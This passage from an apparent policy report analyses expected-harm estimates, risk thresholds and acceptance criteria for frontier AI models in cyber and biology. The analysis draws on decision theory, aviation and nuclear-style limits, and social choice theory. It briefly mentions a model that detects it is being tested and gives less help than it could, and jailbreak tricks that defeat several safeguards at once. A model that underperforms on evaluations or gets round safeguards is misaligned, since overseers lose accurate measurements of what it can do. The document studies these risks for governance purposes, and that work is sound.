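| 1 | phishing, common malware | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | email fraud against businesses, ransomware against small firms | $23.25 billion |
| 3 | ransomware and data theft at large companies | $18 billion |
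| 4 | zero-day attacks on hardened targets, attacks through software suppliers | $0.24 billion |
| 5 | attacks on critical infrastructure and national systems | $0.01 billion |
| All | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk for comparison. To reduce expected harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective use of the model to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. They guess that vetted access would do this. They give it a multiplier of 0.001 for tier 1, because unskilled criminals rarely get through identity checks, and 0.09 for tier 5, because states can pose as ordinary customers. This brings expected harm to $0.32 billion a year. But they have no measurements to support the multipliers, and describe them as targets for an auditor to check.

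The other inputs are also mostly the researchers' own assumptions. They chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion. They also apply the 60% success rate only to the added attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would carry out 5,000 more successful attacks. That would raise the $12 billion entry by $20 billion, to $32 billion.

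### What happens at the billion-dollar line

If expected harm is to set a capability threshold, it has to separate models that need extra safeguards from models that don't. The cyber calculation doesn't do this:

| Full attacks completed on the test range | Added harm per year | Share of public exposure allowed under a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | $55.9 billion | 1.8% |
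| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |

A model that never completes the attack is still fifty times over the limit and needs almost the same restrictions as Mythos Preview. This is because about 73% of the Mythos total comes from tiers 1 and 2, and Anterola and colleagues keep those amounts fixed regardless of the model's score on the range. The amounts should presumably be lower for a much weaker model, but the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so a model with a fiftieth of the assumed effect on phishing and fraud would still reach it.

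The limit would work better if the calculation left out tiers 1 and 2. The three totals would then be about $0.25 billion, $6.25 billion and $18.25 billion, and a model would cross the $1 billion limit once its success rate in tier 3 passed 2.5%. However, leaving out those tiers would need a justification, because they account for most of the harm.

The comparison also sets California's $1 billion, which refers to damage from a single incident, against a yearly total of $67.9 billion made up largely of small crimes, such as phishing attacks that cost $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference point.

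In their table, only the two attacks in tier 5 do more than $1 billion of damage on average. Multiplying out the entries for those two gives 0.0026 extra successful attacks a year, or about one every 380 years. So the model adds a yearly total of 68 times the amount in the law, but hardly any incidents of the size the law describes.

That reassuring figure depends on the assumption that Mythos Preview gives very little help with attacks of this kind. If a later model let newcomers succeed 10% of the time, the rate the table uses for existing tier 5 attackers, the extra billion-dollar incidents would go from one in 380 years to one in seven years. A company watching only the yearly total would see it rise by less than 1%, from $67.9 billion to $68.5 billion. Such a model isn't a remote possibility, because OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber.

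### Two success rates for one attack

The 60% success rate is the only input that comes from testing Mythos Preview, and a second route to the same quantity gives a very different answer. Anterola and colleagues also break the attack into phases and assign each a probability, given that the earlier ones succeeded:

| Phase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 1.00 |
| Getting in | 0.60 |
| Running malicious code | 0.50 |
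| Gaining higher privileges | 0.70 |
| Spreading through the network | 0.65 |
| Collecting data | 0.90 |
| Getting the data out | 0.85 |
| Causing damage or getting paid | 0.80 |
| All eight | 0.084 |

Chance can't explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.084. Six successes in ten tries give a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.88 for the true rate, which is well above 0.084.

Anterola and colleagues point out that the phase probabilities describe ransomware attacks on small firms, whereas the test range ends with the takeover of a corporate network. When they varied the values for the two phases that matter most on the range, spreading through the network and getting the data out, the product moved between 0.05 and 0.12, far below 0.60. They do not resolve the disagreement, and they use the range result.

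With 0.084, the entry for ransomware against large companies would fall from $12 billion to $1.7 billion, but the total would fall only to $52.4 billion. A sevenfold disagreement about how well the model attacks large companies therefore changes the total by less than a quarter. This makes the total easier to defend, but it also means the total contains little information about the model.

### The researchers' defence

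Anterola and colleagues reply that their proposed trigger, a complete attack on the test range, doesn't depend on the dollar figure and "would stand even if the expected-harm figures were revised". They justify it by a change they observed directly, since no model before 2026 had completed the range.

This does protect the trigger, but it amounts to admitting that the trigger is an ordinary capability threshold based on test results. Koessler and colleagues wanted the limit on risk to help determine the capability level, and in this case it didn't.

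The dollar calculation supports a narrower claim, that public release of such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Anterola and colleagues tested it in two main ways:

| Change to the calculation | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI-assisted defence prevents 25% of the added harm in tiers 1 and 2 | $55.5 billion |
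| It prevents 50% | $43.1 billion |
| It prevents 75% | $30.7 billion |
| It prevents all of it | $18.25 billion |

The defence test matters because the main calculation counts AI's help to attackers but not to defenders. Banks and email providers already use AI against fraud and phishing, which account for most of the added harm.

None of these tests varies the assumed rise in attempts, which is 10% to 20% in the first three tiers. But with everything else unchanged, the total drops below $1 billion only if the increases are about 0.15% to 0.3%, so the narrow claim looks fairly safe unless AI also weakens attacks on large companies. The claim that vetted access is good enough is much weaker because it depends entirely on the guessed multipliers.

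Anterola and colleagues also skipped the simulation in the sixth step, so their totals are single values with no probability attached. They don't show, for example, how likely a given release is to add more than $20 billion in harm.

### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues write the same formula for a biological attack but do not calculate a result, because all three inputs are missing. The yearly number of attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed the success rate for a complete attack, and the death toll is hypothetical.

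Suppose, for illustration, that experts can say only that there will be between 0.01 and 1 attempts a year, that 0.1% to 10% of them will succeed, and that a success will kill between 100 and a million people. Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.001 expected deaths a year, and multiplying the highest gives 100,000. The top of that range is a hundred million times the bottom, compared with a factor of ten for the cybercrime baseline.

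Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. If no attack has succeeded in thirty years, for example, one can be 95% confident that the average rate over that period was below one per decade. But that limit applies only to the past, before attackers had today's models.

The formula still helps to show where AI could make a difference. An attack has six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. Because the probabilities multiply, improving a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the overall chance of success, while improving one that succeeds 1% of the time could raise it as much as a hundredfold. AI models already help a lot with planning, but acquiring, formulating and delivering are the stages that hold attackers back. These depend more on physical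 work and hands-on skill, and benchmarks cover them worst.

Anterola and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from this. Attackers may have several ways to acquire or deliver an agent, and two independent routes that each have a 10% chance of success give a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are also weakening the physical barriers.

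Existing trials don't settle how much AI helps overall. A RAND experiment published in 2024 found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without the language models of the time. Anthropic's trials with experts found that Claude Opus 4 raised scores on written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. A model might also detect that it is in a trial and give less help than it could.

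Researchers lack estimates of AI's effect on each stage of an attack. They also lack a widely accepted measure that covers the whole attack and leaves room for models to improve. Until both exist, Anterola and colleagues only sketch a rule in which companies would act once a simulation showed a large enough increase, concentrated in the three stages that now hold attackers back.

They would measure biological harm in casualties, to avoid a disputed conversion into dollars. Cyber and biological harm would therefore have the same formula but different units. A company comparing $10 billion of cyber harm with 300 deaths from biological harm would still need a conversion rate, such as the transport department's value of a statistical life or the $20 million per casualty that California's two limits imply.

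The risk from AI research is even harder to express in a common unit. Faster AI progress could worsen every other risk, but it has no victims or attack pathway of its own and no historical precedent, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead.

### Equal averages, different risks

Even with perfect estimates, expected harm treats some very different situations as the same. These three invented models each cause an average of one death a year:

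| Model | Event | Yearly frequency | Chance of no deaths in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | attacks that kill one person | 1 | almost zero |
| Y | an attack that kills 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Z | a pandemic that kills 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 99.999% |

There is a serious case for treating them as equal. If the deaths fall randomly across the population, each person is as likely to die from one model as from another. A government that would spend more to stop Z than to stop X chooses a policy under which more people die on average.

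But hospitals, governments and families could cope with ten million separate deaths over ten million years, and might not cope with ten million in a few months. People could also correct a mistake sooner with X, because investigators would probably notice the first few deaths and the company could withdraw the model. Z's disaster would come without warning, and a century without deaths would hardly show whether its risk was one in 10 million or one in 10,000.

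A defender of expected harm can build this into the measure of severity by counting ten million deaths in one event as more than ten million times as bad as one death. The formula then works as before, so the objection applies to averaging deaths or dollars rather than to averaging in general.

However, someone has to choose the weighting, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Z is about five times as bad as X if severity grows with the number of deaths to the power of 1.1, but ten million times as bad if it grows with the square, and neither exponent comes from evidence about AI.

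### Fat tails

Averages also cause a statistical problem when losses have a fat tail, meaning that rare, extreme losses make up much of the total. Losses from wars and pandemics have fat tails, whereas human height has a thin one, since no adult is ten times as tall as another.

A simple example is the power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

(*m* ÷ *x*)^α

where *m* is the smallest possible loss and α controls the tail. A lower α means a fatter tail. For attacks that each cost at least $1 million:

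| α | Median loss | Mean loss | Chance that an attack costs over $1 billion | Share of all damage from the worst 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 66% |

A typical attack costs nearly the same in every row, but the mean in the last row is more than five times the mean in the first. When α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the calculated average keeps climbing as more data are added. Real losses have an upper limit, at most the wealth of the world, but the average then depends heavily on where that limit is.

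Suppose analysts have records of 50 attacks from the last row. There is a 61% chance that the records include none of the worst 1% of attacks, which cause two-thirds of the damage. Most analysts with a sample of this size would therefore underestimate the mean, and they couldn't detect the error from their data.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total when tails are fat, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. Their experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, but the ranges express uncertainty about the average, not how much attacks vary. The simulation also draws damage from a distribution with a fixed maximum. The calculation by Anterola and colleagues has no tail, because it assigns the same damage to every successful attack of a given kind.

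Extreme losses may also be growing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports an International Monetary Fund finding that the largest cyber losses grew fourfold between 2017 and 2024. An average based on earlier years would miss much of that growth.

### Limiting how often each size of event may happen

Regulators of some dangerous industries supplement the average with a frequency-severity curve, usually called an F–N curve, which plots the number of deaths, N, against F, the yearly frequency of events that kill at least that many people. A second line on the chart marks the limit, and a plant fails the test if its curve rises above that line anywhere. Engineers use such curves for dams and chemical plants, where most years pass without a death but one failure can kill many people.

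The slope of the limit expresses an attitude to catastrophe. If an event ten times as large must be ten times as rare, the regulator is treating all deaths alike. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, is steeper:

| Deaths in one event | Highest allowed yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. The difference is easy to see with models X, Y and Z. Take one invented limit of 2 ÷ N events a year and another of 2 ÷ N²:

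| Model | Frequency of its event | Limit of 2 ÷ N | Limit of 2 ÷ N² |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 (passes) | 2 (passes) |
| Y | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 (passes) | 1 in 50 million (fails) |
| Z | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 million (passes) | 1 in 50 trillion (fails) |

The steeper limit lets a regulator reject Y and Z while accepting X, which no limit on average deaths could do. It also caps the expected number of deaths per year, which is the sum of F over every value of N. A risk on the 2 ÷ N line for every size up to 10 million deaths would kill 33 people a year on average, and this figure keeps growing if larger events are possible. On the 2 ÷ N² line, the average is about 3.3, however large the events can get.

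A plant can fail an F–N limit, though, while another with a much higher average death toll passes. Under the 2 ÷ N limit, a plant whose only possible accident kills 1,000 people at a frequency of 0.0021 a year would fail, because the limit for 1,000 deaths is 0.002. It would average 2.1 deaths a year. The plant whose curve follows the limit everywhere would pass with an average of 33. It would be sensible for a regulator to check the average as well as the curve.

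Existing regulators also disagree widely about how much risk is unacceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. AI regulators who copied a limit from another industry would have to explain which one they chose and why.

For AI, a regulator would also have to decide whose events to count toward the limit. If twenty models are each just below it, the public may face nearly twenty times the risk that the limit allows. The curve also requires estimates for rare events, for which there is the least evidence. A company could at least use incident records to draw the upper part of the curve for ordinary cyberattacks, and show the rest as a range.

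If Anterola and colleagues' cyber table were put in this form, the phishing losses that dominate its total would all be at the small end, and a rise in billion-dollar incidents from one every 380 years to one every seven would stand out at the large end. But a chart of deaths can't include dollar losses. The company would need a second chart for money, with its own limit, and a model could meet one limit and exceed the other.

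## Deciding without an exchange rate

With an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, a company could decide what to do about a model that meets the limit on one and exceeds the limit on the other. For some harms, such as a loss of democratic control, there may be no defensible rate, and the company still has to decide without one.

### No common unit and no ranking

Ruth Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) starts from the idea that incommensurable things "lack a common measure". This is weaker than being incomparable, which means that nobody can rank the two things. Someone can be certain that a pandemic is worse than a rigged council election without knowing how many times worse. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz uses both words for the stronger case, in which neither thing is better and the two aren't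 equally good.

If a company knew what each release plan would lead to, it could choose a plan just by ranking the outcomes from best to worst. When the outcomes are uncertain, a ranking is often not enough. For example, to compare a 1% chance of the pandemic with a 30% chance of the rigged election, the company has to know roughly how much worse the pandemic is.

### One death fewer

Suppose Kestrel's company has two release plans. Under Open, it sells Kestrel to the public, which carries a 1% yearly chance of an attack on hospitals that kills 100 people. Under State, it gives Kestrel only to one government's security agency, which carries a 1% yearly chance that the agency uses it to steal a national election. A committee considers both plans at length and can't call either better. Then an engineer finds a change to Open that would reduce the attack's death toll to 99, creating a third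 plan, Open+.

The case fits what Chang calls the small-improvement argument:

1. Open is neither better nor worse than State.
2. Open+ is better than Open.
3. Open+ is not better than State.
4. So Open and State are not equally good either, because anything better than Open would then be better than State.

R. Duncan Luce, who later helped to invent conjoint measurement, published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

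The second premise is hard to dispute, since Open+ is the same plan with one fewer death. The first and third rest on the committee's judgement, and the committee may be unable to rank the two plans only because it doesn't know enough. If it learned what usually happens to a country after a stolen election, it might find one plan clearly worse. But to reject the third premise while keeping the first, the committee would have to say that saving one person out of 100 is enough to decide between the plans. That would give it an almost exact exchange rate of about 100 deaths per stolen election, which few people would claim to know.

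The argument allows for a rough exchange rate. The same committee might clearly prefer Open if the attack would kill five people and State if it would kill 50,000. Under its values, the rate then lies somewhere between those figures, which is enough to decide every case outside that range.

### Parity, vagueness and revealed rates

Chang thinks that the two plans are "on a par" inside the range. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) presents this as a fourth way in which things can compare, alongside better, worse and equally good. Her chaining argument is meant to show that such plans are comparable. It starts with an attack that kills 50,000 people, which makes Open clearly worse than State, and lowers the toll by one death at a time. Chang assumes that such a small difference in only one respect can't make two comparable things incomparable. If so, Open is still comparable with State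 when the toll reaches 100. The argument is open to doubt because it resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough grains does.

John Broome thinks that the comparison is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that Open is better than State. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for parity. If there were a middle zone where it is plainly false that either plan is better, it would have a blurred edge where Open starts to become better. At that edge, it would be false that State is better but not false that Open is. By Broome's "collapsing principle", Open would then simply be better, so the edge couldn't be blurred. Since such edges obviously are blurred, he concludes that there is no middle zone.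 Elson replies in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* that the principle would produce a contradiction from any borderline case, and is therefore "either false or empty". That weakens Broome's argument against parity, but vagueness could still be the right account of Kestrel's two plans, and it has the advantage of needing no fourth relation.

The most useful thing for the committee to know is whether its members merely lack information, in which case research on stolen elections might settle the choice. If instead the plans are on a par or the comparison is vague, more research won't help, and the committee may have to choose without a decisive reason.

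If a company is free to choose either plan, a series of choices can leave it with a worse plan than one it rejected. Suppose it picks State over Open this year. Next year it switches to a weaker version of Open, under which the attack would kill 105 people, because that version is also on a par with State. Each choice looks permissible, yet the company now has a plan that is plainly worse than Open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's answer is that rejecting Open also meant rejecting anything worse than Open, so the company may switch only if it disowns its first decision. Chang's answer is that by committing itself to State, the company gives itself a new reason to stay with it. On either view, the company would need to record its trade-offs and explain any departure from them.

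The company will choose something, but its choices need not reveal an exchange rate between deaths and stolen elections. If it chooses Open over State, it acts as if a stolen election were worse than 100 deaths, which sets only a lower limit on the rate. If it later chooses State over Open+, it acts as if a stolen election were less bad than 99 deaths, so no single rate fits both choices.

The reply is more convincing as a warning about waste. Suppose the company accepts 50 extra expected deaths for one model to cut the chance of a stolen election by one percentage point, but refuses to accept five for another model to get the same cut. Reversing both decisions would reduce expected deaths by 45 and leave the total election risk unchanged. This holds whether or not a true exchange rate exists. The company therefore has a reason to pick one rate from the defensible range and use it throughout,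 as a convention it has to justify.

### Dominance

The argument for reversing those two decisions relies on dominance, which doesn't require an exchange rate. Under this rule, one option is better than another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The rule is about as safe as any in decision theory, and it works even on ordinal scales.

Many authors write "not worse" where the rule should have "at least as good". The two phrases mean the same thing unless some options are on a par, in which case neither option is worse than the other, but neither is at least as good. The philosopher Hedden points out that "not worse" then produces circles, in which each option beats the next and the last beats the first.

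Dominance often cannot rank two options. If two models' rankings on different harms were independent, like coin tosses, one model would dominate the other in half of cases with two harms, but in only one case in 512 with the ten kinds of harm in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Real rankings are probably more alike, because a more capable model tends to be more dangerous in several domains at once. But it also tends to be more useful, so neither model is likely to dominate once usefulness counts as a criterion. The rule is most helpful for discarding options, such as a safeguard that costs more than another and protects less against every harm.

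### Strict priority for preventing extinction

A company could instead give strict priority to preventing one harm. If that harm were human extinction, the company would choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction and consider other harms only to break ties. James Griffin uses the term "trumping" for this kind of priority, in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of the other.

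Such a rule conflicts with expected utility theory, which rests on several axioms about preferences. One of them, continuity, concerns three outcomes, such as no harm, 1,000 deaths and extinction. The axiom requires that some gamble between the best and the worst outcome be preferable to the middle one, provided that the probability *p* of the worst is small enough. The expected utility of that gamble is

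(1 − *p*) × *u*(no harm) + *p* × *u*(extinction)

As *p* shrinks, this value approaches the utility of no harm, so it must eventually exceed the utility of 1,000 deaths. Under strict priority, the 1,000 deaths remain preferable however small *p* is, so no finite utilities can represent the rule. A company following it would accept 1,000 certain deaths to avoid a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of extinction.

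A supporter of strict priority could reject the axiom, but the practical problem would remain. Suppose one safeguard lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100 million, and another is certain to prevent a million deaths. Strict priority selects the first. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median AI expert's and median superforecaster's estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed by 2.6 percentage points, more than two million times the reduction that decides this case. Since almost any decision might change the probability of extinction by some tiny amount, ties would be very rare, and preventing a million deaths would almost never affect the choice.

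A large finite weight avoids this. If extinction counts as eight billion deaths, the first safeguard saves 80 expected lives and loses by a wide margin. It would win only if extinction counted as more than 100 trillion deaths. Someone who cares about all future generations might defend a weight that large, but it would still be an exchange rate.

Another repair is to treat small differences in extinction risk as ties. Suppose a company ignores any difference below 0.1 percentage points:

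| Model | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| J | 0.50% | 300 |
| K | 0.56% | 200 |
| L | 0.62% | 100 |

J and K tie on extinction risk, so the company prefers K, which causes fewer other deaths. It prefers L to K for the same reason. But it prefers J to L, because J's extinction risk is 0.12 points lower. These preferences form a cycle, so the company's decision depends on which pair it compares first.

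A fixed limit doesn't have this defect. If the company rejects every model with an extinction risk above 0.6%, it rules out L, then chooses K over J because K does better on other deaths. Noise in the estimates then matters mainly for models close to the limit.

### Separate limits and their sum

Most company frameworks extend this idea to every harm they cover, setting a threshold for each domain and tying safeguards to it. Such a rule is non-compensatory, so a good result in cyber can't offset a bad one in biology, as it could under a compensatory rule such as a limit on total expected harm. Separate limits need no exchange rate because each harm is compared only with its own limit, in its own unit. They also suit how companies work, since the biology team can check its threshold without waiting for the cyber team.

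But several risks that are each just acceptable can add up to one that isn't. Every signatory of the EU Code has to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Imagine that each has a limit of 1% a year, and that a model scores 0.9% on all four. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 0.009)⁴ ≈ 3.55%

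The model passes every test. Another model with a 1.1% risk in biology and none elsewhere fails, even though its total risk is less than a third of the first model's.

More models and more developers make the gap larger:

| Models in use, each with four risks of 0.9% | Yearly chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One model | 3.55% |
| Four models from one company | 13.5% |
| One model from each of six companies | 19.5% |
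| Four models from each of six companies | 58% |

Independence is a doubtful assumption because one trick for getting past a model's refusals might unlock help with both weapons and hacking, and rival companies often use similar safeguards. If the four catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one from a single model would stay at 0.9%, but the harm would be that of all four combined. If no two could happen in the same year, the chance would be 3.6%. It can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, so a limit of 0.25% on each would keep the total within 1% however the risks are related.

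Adding these probabilities requires only an agreed threshold for catastrophe in each domain, not an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. But all catastrophes then count the same, whether they barely cross the threshold or far exceed it.

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires each signatory to justify how its criteria ensure that every identified risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, with a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. The signatory chooses the method. A company that defines its tiers only by capability cannot add them up, because they are ordinal, so it would have to estimate probabilities or defend an overall judgement in words.

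### How aviation divides a total

Aircraft regulators solved a similar problem by starting with the total. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the limit of one in a billion per flight hour to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
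2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's own systems, so all catastrophic system failures together should happen less than once in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion.

The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a slightly different history, in which systems had been causing about four accidents per 10 million hours and regulators set the target at one to improve on that. In either version, the limit for each failure condition is a share of the total target, and it depends on a guess about how many such conditions an aircraft has. If an aircraft had 300, each at its limit, the total would be three times the target.

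Regulators don't have to weigh deaths against dollars here, because they put every failure that would kill two or more people in the same class. They also don't rely on the calculated probability alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and a calculated one in a billion doesn't suffice if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The calculations often multiply the probabilities of separate failures, so engineers must check that the failures are independent. They look for equipment installed close together, outside events such as fire or a bird strike that could damage several systems, and shared errors in design or maintenance.

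To copy this, AI regulators would first need a total, which means naming an event, a period and a unit of exposure. Suppose they allow a yearly chance of one in 1,000 that AI contributes to an attack or accident that kills more than 1,000 people. They hold back a tenth for causes that nobody has thought of and divide the rest equally among six companies. Each company then divides its share among 20 pathways to disaster:

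0.001 × 0.9 ÷ 6 ÷ 20 = 0.0000075

That is about one in 133,000 a year for each pathway. A company would need about 400,000 years of trouble-free operation to demonstrate that rate from experience alone with 95% confidence. It would instead have to combine several barriers, as aircraft designers do. With one serious attempt a year, two independent barriers that each fail once in 365 attempts would be enough.

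The analogy with aircraft is weakest here. The FAA intends its numbers only for "statistically controllable" hazards, such as worn parts. A criminal trying to misuse a model looks for a single method that defeats both barriers, and once it works, others can repeat it. The list of pathways is also much less certain than a list of aircraft failures, because a general-purpose model has no fixed set of functions.

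AI would also need someone to manage the total risk from all developers. Aviation's limit is per flight hour, so the expected number of accidents can rise as people fly more. If AI regulators want to cap the risk to society as a whole, each company's share has to shrink when another company enters the market. No single developer can enforce this, and limits that developers set for themselves don't cap the total.

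Dividing a risk budget equally is convenient but can be wasteful, since some risks are far easier to reduce than others. American launch regulators gained flexibility when they replaced three separate limits with one combined limit. A company that wanted the same flexibility would have to express all its risks in comparable units. With fixed shares, it would need only an agreed definition of catastrophe.

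### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

A limit decides whether one model is acceptable, but companies also have to rank several models, for instance to choose which gets stronger safeguards first. Suppose three models rank as follows:

| Risk | Most dangerous | Second | Least dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | P | Q | R |
| Cyber | Q | R | P |
| Loss of control | R | P | Q |

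P is more dangerous than Q on two of the three risks, Q is more dangerous than R on two, and R is more dangerous than P on two. Ranking them by a majority of risks therefore produces a cycle. This is the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 paradox of voting, with risks in place of voters.

Kenneth Arrow proved that the fault isn't peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions, which for risks would be:

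- **Unrestricted domain.** The method works for any combination of rankings.
- **Ordering.** The result is a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle.
- **Weak Pareto.** If P is more dangerous than Q on every risk, P is more dangerous overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of P and Q depends only on how each risk ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single risk always prevails, whatever the others indicate.

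With three or more models, no method satisfies all five conditions. Under any method that meets the first four, one criterion decides every comparison between two models unless they tie on that criterion. Strict priority for preventing extinction is such a method, so the theorem gives it a kind of support. If a company has only rankings and insists on the first four conditions, one criterion will decide in this way, and the company may as well choose which one.

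Adding up rank positions violates independence. Suppose four models are ranked on each risk, with four points for the most dangerous, three for the second, and so on. The ranking in biology is P, Q, R, S, and in both cyber and loss of control it is Q, P, R, S. Q is the most dangerous overall, with 11 points to P's 10. New tests then show that R and S are both more dangerous than Q in biology, though still less dangerous than P. Q drops to 9 points and P becomes the most dangerous overall, although nothing has changed in how P and Q compare on any risk.

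Samir Okasha argues in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that choosing between scientific theories by several criteria is formally identical to a standard problem of social choice, so a theorem about elections can apply to criteria too. The same reasoning carries over to comparing models by several risks. Susan Hurley objected, in the case of moral values, that a criterion's ranking can't change as a voter's can, so there is no reason to require a method that handles every possible ranking. Her objection has force once the tests are finished and the rankings are known, but it has less force for a safety framework, because the company adopts its method before testing the models.

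The company may, however, have some idea how the three rankings compare. If general capability drives most dangers, they will usually be similar. Whenever two of them are identical, for example, following the majority of the criteria produces a ranking without circles. Circles should be a bigger problem for specialised models, such as one trained for biology and another for hacking.

The more general solution is to use more information than a ranking contains. Suppose experts grade every risk in a shared language, so that "severe" means the same in cyber as in biology. Ranking models by their median grade then satisfies Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, as long as the number of criteria is odd. Ranking them by their worst grade also satisfies these conditions and seems better suited to safety. A model graded severe in biology but low in the other two areas has a median grade of low,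 which would hide the danger the company is looking for.

This escape depends on the shared language. If the standards for awarding a grade can differ widely between criteria, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's result returns. OpenAI's "High" level has this problem, since nobody has established that it marks equal danger in cyber and biology. Amartya Sen showed that interval scales don't remove the impossibility unless they are comparable with one another. Scales with a true zero also make it possible to multiply the harms, but a zero on one harm then makes the product zero however large the others are, as happened with deaths and dollars.

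The theorem doesn't apply to a pass-or-fail limit, because such a limit doesn't produce a full ranking. The limit is fixed, so whether P passes doesn't depend on Q. It also provides information that a ranking lacks, since a model can be the least dangerous of three in biology and still be over the limit.

Separate limits are therefore a coherent way to decide whether a model may go ahead, provided someone also controls their sum. But a company can't use them to decide which of two failing models to fix first, or whether to spend its next million dollars on biology or cyber. Kestrel's company faces that second choice with its two Tier 2 risks, and will have to either give one risk priority or have its biology and cyber experts agree on a common set of grades.

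## Accepting risk: safeguard costs, benefits and rivals

Once a company has chosen its safeguards, it uses an acceptance criterion to decide whether the residual risk is low enough to proceed. With access restricted to vetted customers, Kestrel, the invented hacking model, still adds $100 million of damage and half a death a year, and the company must decide whether to accept that risk.

### Who decides, and what they must write down

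| Text | Test | Who decides | What the company must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | chief executive or a delegate | capability level, safeguards and how well they work, residual risk |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | benefits justify the risks | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | remaining risk from each threat, overall risk, reasons for proceeding |
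| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | the safety case is adequate | an internal governance body | a safety case for each critical level reached |
| EU Code of Practice | each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin | the company | probability and severity in any adequate format, risk tiers, a justification |

None of the four tests contains a number.

At OpenAI, the decision goes through the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group first considers whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It then assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, given the model's capabilities, the threats, the strength of the safeguards and the baseline risk from other companies' models. It can recommend release or ask for more tests or better protection.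 The group only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI sets a target for how well each safeguard should work, so parts of the assessment are measurable, but its framework has no rule for combining the parts. If refusals, monitoring and identity checks each stop 90% of dangerous requests, one request in 1,000 gets through when the three fail independently, but one in ten gets through when the same requests defeat all three.

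OpenAI also uses two definitions of severe harm. Its governance framework for regulators includes harms about as large as those in California's law, while its Preparedness Framework starts far higher. Yet the upper tiers for cyber and biology have almost the same wording in both documents. If OpenAI had derived its tiers from a tolerable amount of harm, the two definitions should have produced different tiers, unless it makes up the difference with stronger safeguards.

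Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports must explain whether, and if so why, the company believes that the risks "are justified by corresponding benefits". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of implementing the policy, decides together with the chief executive. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. Anthropic doesn't specify a unit for the risk or the benefit. In two of the main claims of its August 2026 report, it describes the "expected harm" from certain kinds of misalignment as "low", although expected harm is normally a calculated quantity.

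Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model that has reached one or more critical levels can be released to outside users only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate for each level reached.

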